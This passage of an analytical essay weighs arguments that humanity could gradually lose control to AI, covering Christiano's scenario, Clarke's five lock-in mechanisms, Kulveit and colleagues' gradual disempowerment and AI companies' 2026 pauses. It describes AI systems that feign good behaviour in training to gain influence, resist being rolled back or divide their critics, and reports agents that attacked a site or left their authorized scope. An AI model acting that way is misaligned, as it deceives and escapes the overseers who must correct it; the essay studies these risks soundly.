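In Christiano's scenario, people would at first notice such failures and repair the proxies. As the world grew more complicated, they would need AI systems for the repairs too, and those systems would also pursue something measurable. People would be getting richer, so well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls the result "going out with a whimper". The theorem about incomplete objectives also describes true value falling while a metric rises,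 but it doesn't include Christiano's claim that people eventually can't intervene.

The second half of his essay describes a more violent failure, in which some systems seek influence for its own sake. They behave well in training because doing so gains them influence, and they stop behaving well once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together.

In comments under the essay, Christiano said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, which makes the forecast less bleak than its reputation. He also said that the period in which people gradually lose control of events could look brief to an onlooker, so "slow" may mean a few years.

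### Whether AI favors what can be measured

The first step has strong support. In both Campbell's example of employment offices and Facebook's system of points for comments, people worked towards a number at the expense of what it was meant to measure.

The second step is less certain. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions singling out measurability, since machine learning also does better where data are plentiful. For example, a country has at most a few hundred yearly figures for its economic output, so machine learning might advance much faster in some parts of economics than in others. The critic suspects that one could write an equally alarming story about any of machine learning's weaknesses.

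One reader replied that AI will probably overcome the other weaknesses, and that the fault most likely to remain is doing what people measure instead of what they mean. Developers are working to prove this prediction wrong. YouTube, for instance, trains its recommendation system on viewers' ratings as well as how long they watch. Better measurements like these bring the two closer, although each one is still a proxy.

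Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, states that the second step assumes researchers haven't solved "intent alignment", the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its users want. A good solution would remove much of the reason for this step, though Clarke worries that the scenario might happen anyway.

### Why organisations would hand over decisions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes several pressures on companies to adopt AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to a competitor that doesn't. A company can copy software for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers also owe minimum wages and social contributions only for human workers.

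Expectations also create a reinforcing loop, which begins before the software is good enough to do the work. If students and employers expect a machine to take over a job, they invest less in learning or teaching it. Fewer people can then do the job well, which strengthens the case for automating it.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described a scenario of competing automated firms in 2021. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 version by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In this scenario, companies automate to work faster, and they prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. They form a "production web", supplying one another and no longer having any commercial reason to protect human well-being.

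Critch's version adds selection between firms. Every manager might want to keep people involved, but the firms that did so would shrink. Competition would have the same effect as copying the best scorers in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests. In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually cedes control in a way that ends in extinction, in addition to other risks. The passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote includes no calculation for this figure, so it is best read as one informed person's opinion.

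Handing over a decision to software can also be the right choice. Clarke used predictive policing software as an example of short-term incentives keeping a biased system in use. Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter on AI alignment, asked in a comment whether people would prefer the alternative, which might mean more crime, higher costs and the biases of human officers. An examiner who compares software only with a perfect decision-maker will reject some improvements.

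Clarke accepted this and replied that one should also count how much each adoption entrenches the software or sets a precedent. Suppose a benefits office wrongly decides 12 cases in 100 and a program wrongly decides 8. Switching is better in the first year. If the program then makes one more error per 100 cases each year, it is as bad as the old office after four years and gets 18 wrong after ten. An office that kept some trained staff could switch back in year five, but one that dismissed them all might have to keep the program. Shah's objection therefore justifies many individual adoptions but leaves open whether their combined effect can be reversed.

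### Whether people would notice and correct the proxies

The LessWrong critic's main objection is that, historically, people have typically tried a new tool on everything, soon seen where it fails, and stopped using it there. The critic's example is the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented an efficient method for a large class of planning problems in the late 1940s and later used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. After he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. Several rounds later he gave up and chose a sensible diet himself.

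Dantzig could see that the computed diet was absurd before he ate any of it. A feed or an automated lender acts before anyone checks its output, and the harm may take years to appear, so his story is poor evidence about delayed effects. Another reply is that Christiano's scenario applies only once AI runs most of the economy, which has never happened. That may be true, but it also means that almost no evidence available today could count against the argument.

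The critic also saw no sign of the scenario at the end of the 2010s, but there is more evidence now. The GPT-4o update was a small but clear case of a proxy diverging from its goal, and OpenAI reversed the update within days. The episode supports the fourth step and counts somewhat against the fifth.

A proxy can be badly distorted without making the world worse than before. Clarke gives the older example of CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and judge their officers. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40 percent. Clarke's source is a podcast, so the figures need checking, but if they are right, half of the reported improvement was false and the other half was still a large gain. Clarke thinks the pressure on academics to publish may likewise do some harm and still be better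 than any obvious replacement.

A more general reason for optimism is that slow harm costs firms money, so they have an incentive to correct it. For example, Google cut back on mobile search ads, and YouTube demoted "trashy" videos.

This works when the harm drives away a firm's own customers and the firm measures for long enough to see it. The German petrol stations that gained from pricing software at drivers' expense had no financial reason to change. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that firms respond to what consumers want because consumers have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI replaced most paid work, losing human customers would cost a firm less than it does now.

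### Five ways to get stuck

Christiano says little in his essay about why people couldn't reverse course, and Clarke set out to explain this. Clarke describes five mechanisms that could produce lock-in, a state in which nobody can undo a harmful arrangement, or can do so only with prohibitive sacrifice.

| Mechanism | How it prevents correction | Clarke's historical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term incentives and collective action | Whoever stops alone loses ground to those who continue | Climate change, farming, New Zealand |
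| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the system block new rules | Climate change |
| Genuine ambiguity | The available measures look good, so people disagree about the harm | Climate change, New Zealand |
| Dependency and lost skills | Society can't function without the system | Farming |
| Opposition | Those who hold the influence resist giving it back | New Zealand |

In discussing climate change, Clarke cites the €251 million that five oil companies spent lobbying the European Union from 2010. Delay in acting on climate change did lasting damage because of physical processes, and no comparable process would keep a society from replacing its software.

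Early farming shows how people can become dependent on a practice. Farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, although researchers dispute some of the evidence. Farming communities could feed more people, so they grew and displaced their neighbors. After some generations, a community had too many members to go back to living by hunting and had probably forgotten some of the skills.

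Clarke considers the colonisation of New Zealand a fairly close analogy. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Trade with the British made them better off at first, and any tribe that refused to trade for guns risked defeat by tribes that had them. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori text of the Treaty of Waitangi. The British later broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war, and by 1872 they had a large influence over the country's future. Each trade could make sense for the tribe that made it and still weaken the Māori as a whole.

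These cases show that each mechanism can operate, but not how often it does, because Clarke picked them as examples of lasting loss. Clarke recommends looking for cases where the mechanisms did not become established. One candidate is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out profitable chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

The first three mechanisms mostly cause delay, while the last two could make a loss permanent. Shah also expects lock-in to come mainly from dependency and opposition. Christiano explains the opposition on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, saying that by the late stages almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI system that doesn't want the changes rolled back. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he describes a world where very few people understand the most important fields, which would make dependency worse.

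How far a system would resist being changed or replaced depends on its time horizon. Clarke imagines an automated police service whose objective is to minimize complaints by the end of each day. A ten-year campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless wouldn't serve that objective, but the system might still give better protection to people who don't complain. A system with broader abilities and a longer horizon could gain from dividing its critics or cutting funds for research into alternatives. Lengthening the horizon helps with clickbait but could therefore make this danger worse.

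The speed of change also matters. Slow harm may never produce an event alarming enough to make people act, while very fast change could leave no chance to act after the first alarming event. Clarke leans towards thinking faster change is worse, because institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

Carl Shulman, in a comment on Christiano's essay, doubts that a society would stay partly in control for long, so on his view a permanent but mild loss of influence is the least likely result. If AI systems were fairly well behaved, people would use them to build better ones and to undo things like click-driven manipulation. If people could no longer do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Clarke leaves the severity open, with possibilities ranging from slow extinction to a world better than today's in which human values are only one influence among many.

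### Losing influence without any faulty system

Kulveit and colleagues go further than Christiano by arguing that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. States depend on the cooperation of taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

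States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Other governments might also become less accountable if AI companies came to supply most of their tax revenue. The comparison is better evidence for weaker accountability than for a complete loss of citizens' influence, since even an oil state needs human police.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative when people stay well off but direct a falling share of what happens. If an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the part that people direct grows from 90 to 200, they direct more than twice as much as before, but their share drops from 90 to 20 percent. Disempowerment is absolute when people can no longer secure basic needs, for example because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

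Kulveit and colleagues also argue against relying on one institution to correct another. If automation removes people's wages and the state pays them an income instead, the economic problem shrinks, but people depend on a government that needs them less. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* likewise places much of the work of managing this risk outside the AI systems, in how society adopts them and meets people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements, taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight, but they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

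Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different route to catastrophe. Her accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller harms from AI weaken society until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her example, set in 2040, involves no superintelligent system. Manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment have already worn down trust when a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

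Her hypothesis depends on a threshold. Suppose a serious disruption happens every three months and takes one month to repair. If lost staff and lost trust stretch each repair to two months, society still recovers every time. At four months, each disruption begins before people have repaired the last one, and the damage piles up. A regulator could miss this if it examined and approved each AI product separately, or if it looked only for delayed effects across a single market.

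Kasirzadeh replies to two objections. The first is that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. But connections also let help spread, and the pandemic did not cause a collapse. The second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She agrees that the complexity is real and calls for monitoring and simulation. But until someone specifies the thresholds in advance, almost any series of bad events would seem to fit the hypothesis.

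Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only reinforcing feedback. People organise, strike, vote and refuse to use things, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. This is the best reason to doubt that a decline would be smooth. His objection is somewhat overstated, because Kasirzadeh's diagram includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss why protest might stop working. Opposition may also do damage, and Jedlička himself expects major social conflict, possibly before the most capable systems arrive. If he is right, the future is harder to predict but not clearly safer.

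### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies' recent conduct is evidence about whether competitors can stop. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company had found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In September it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

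Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Yet Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks in August.

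The pauses count against the strongest form of the collective action argument, in which no company can ever risk stopping. Giving up a planned release is a real sacrifice. But the faults were sudden, alarming and easy to trace to one company's systems, and GPT-6.1 Astra had no public users who depended on it. Slow harm from a popular product has none of these features, so Facebook's slow removal of the points for anger is a closer comparison.

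Anthropic's revision is direct evidence for the mechanism that Clarke lists first. A pledge to pause matters most when a rival is close behind, and the company withdrew its pledge for that case. Together, the year's events should make it seem less likely that companies will ignore a visible emergency, but they give little reason to change our estimate of how companies would treat a gradual loss that raises their revenue.

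### Observations that should change the estimate

Some observations in the table draw on measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

| Step | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goals are easier to pursue | Teams given long-term goals keep returning to short-term metrics | Products judged on yearly outcomes compete equally well |
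| AI widens the gap | New models improve much faster on scored tasks than on advice that people judge years later | Long-term follow-up shows the advice improving as fast |
| Decisions pass to AI | Companies let AI systems spend more money and settle more major decisions without approval | Firms that keep human approval hold their market share |
| Proxies and goals come apart | Official figures improve while independent surveys get worse | The two agree for years, including in groups that depend most on the system |
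| Nobody can reverse it | Organisations can't work without the system, or their attempts to limit it keep failing | Organisations withdraw widely used systems and recover quickly |

Several of these signs have other possible causes. Labor's share of income could fall because of trade or tax policy, for example, so a change in one figure should move an estimate only slightly. A fall in that share would be stronger evidence if laws also became harder for people to understand and fewer students trained for the affected jobs. Clarke suggests that researchers publish the warning signs they expect before any appear, which would make the signs harder to dismiss later.

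An examiner can test the last step on a small scale. A hospital group could run one site for a week without its scheduling software, or a lender could have staff decide a random 1% of applications unaided. The examiner would record how long the staff took, how many errors they made, and who tried to cancel the exercise. If staff take longer and make more errors each year the exercise is repeated, the organisation is losing its ability to reverse course, even if every metric the software reports is improving.
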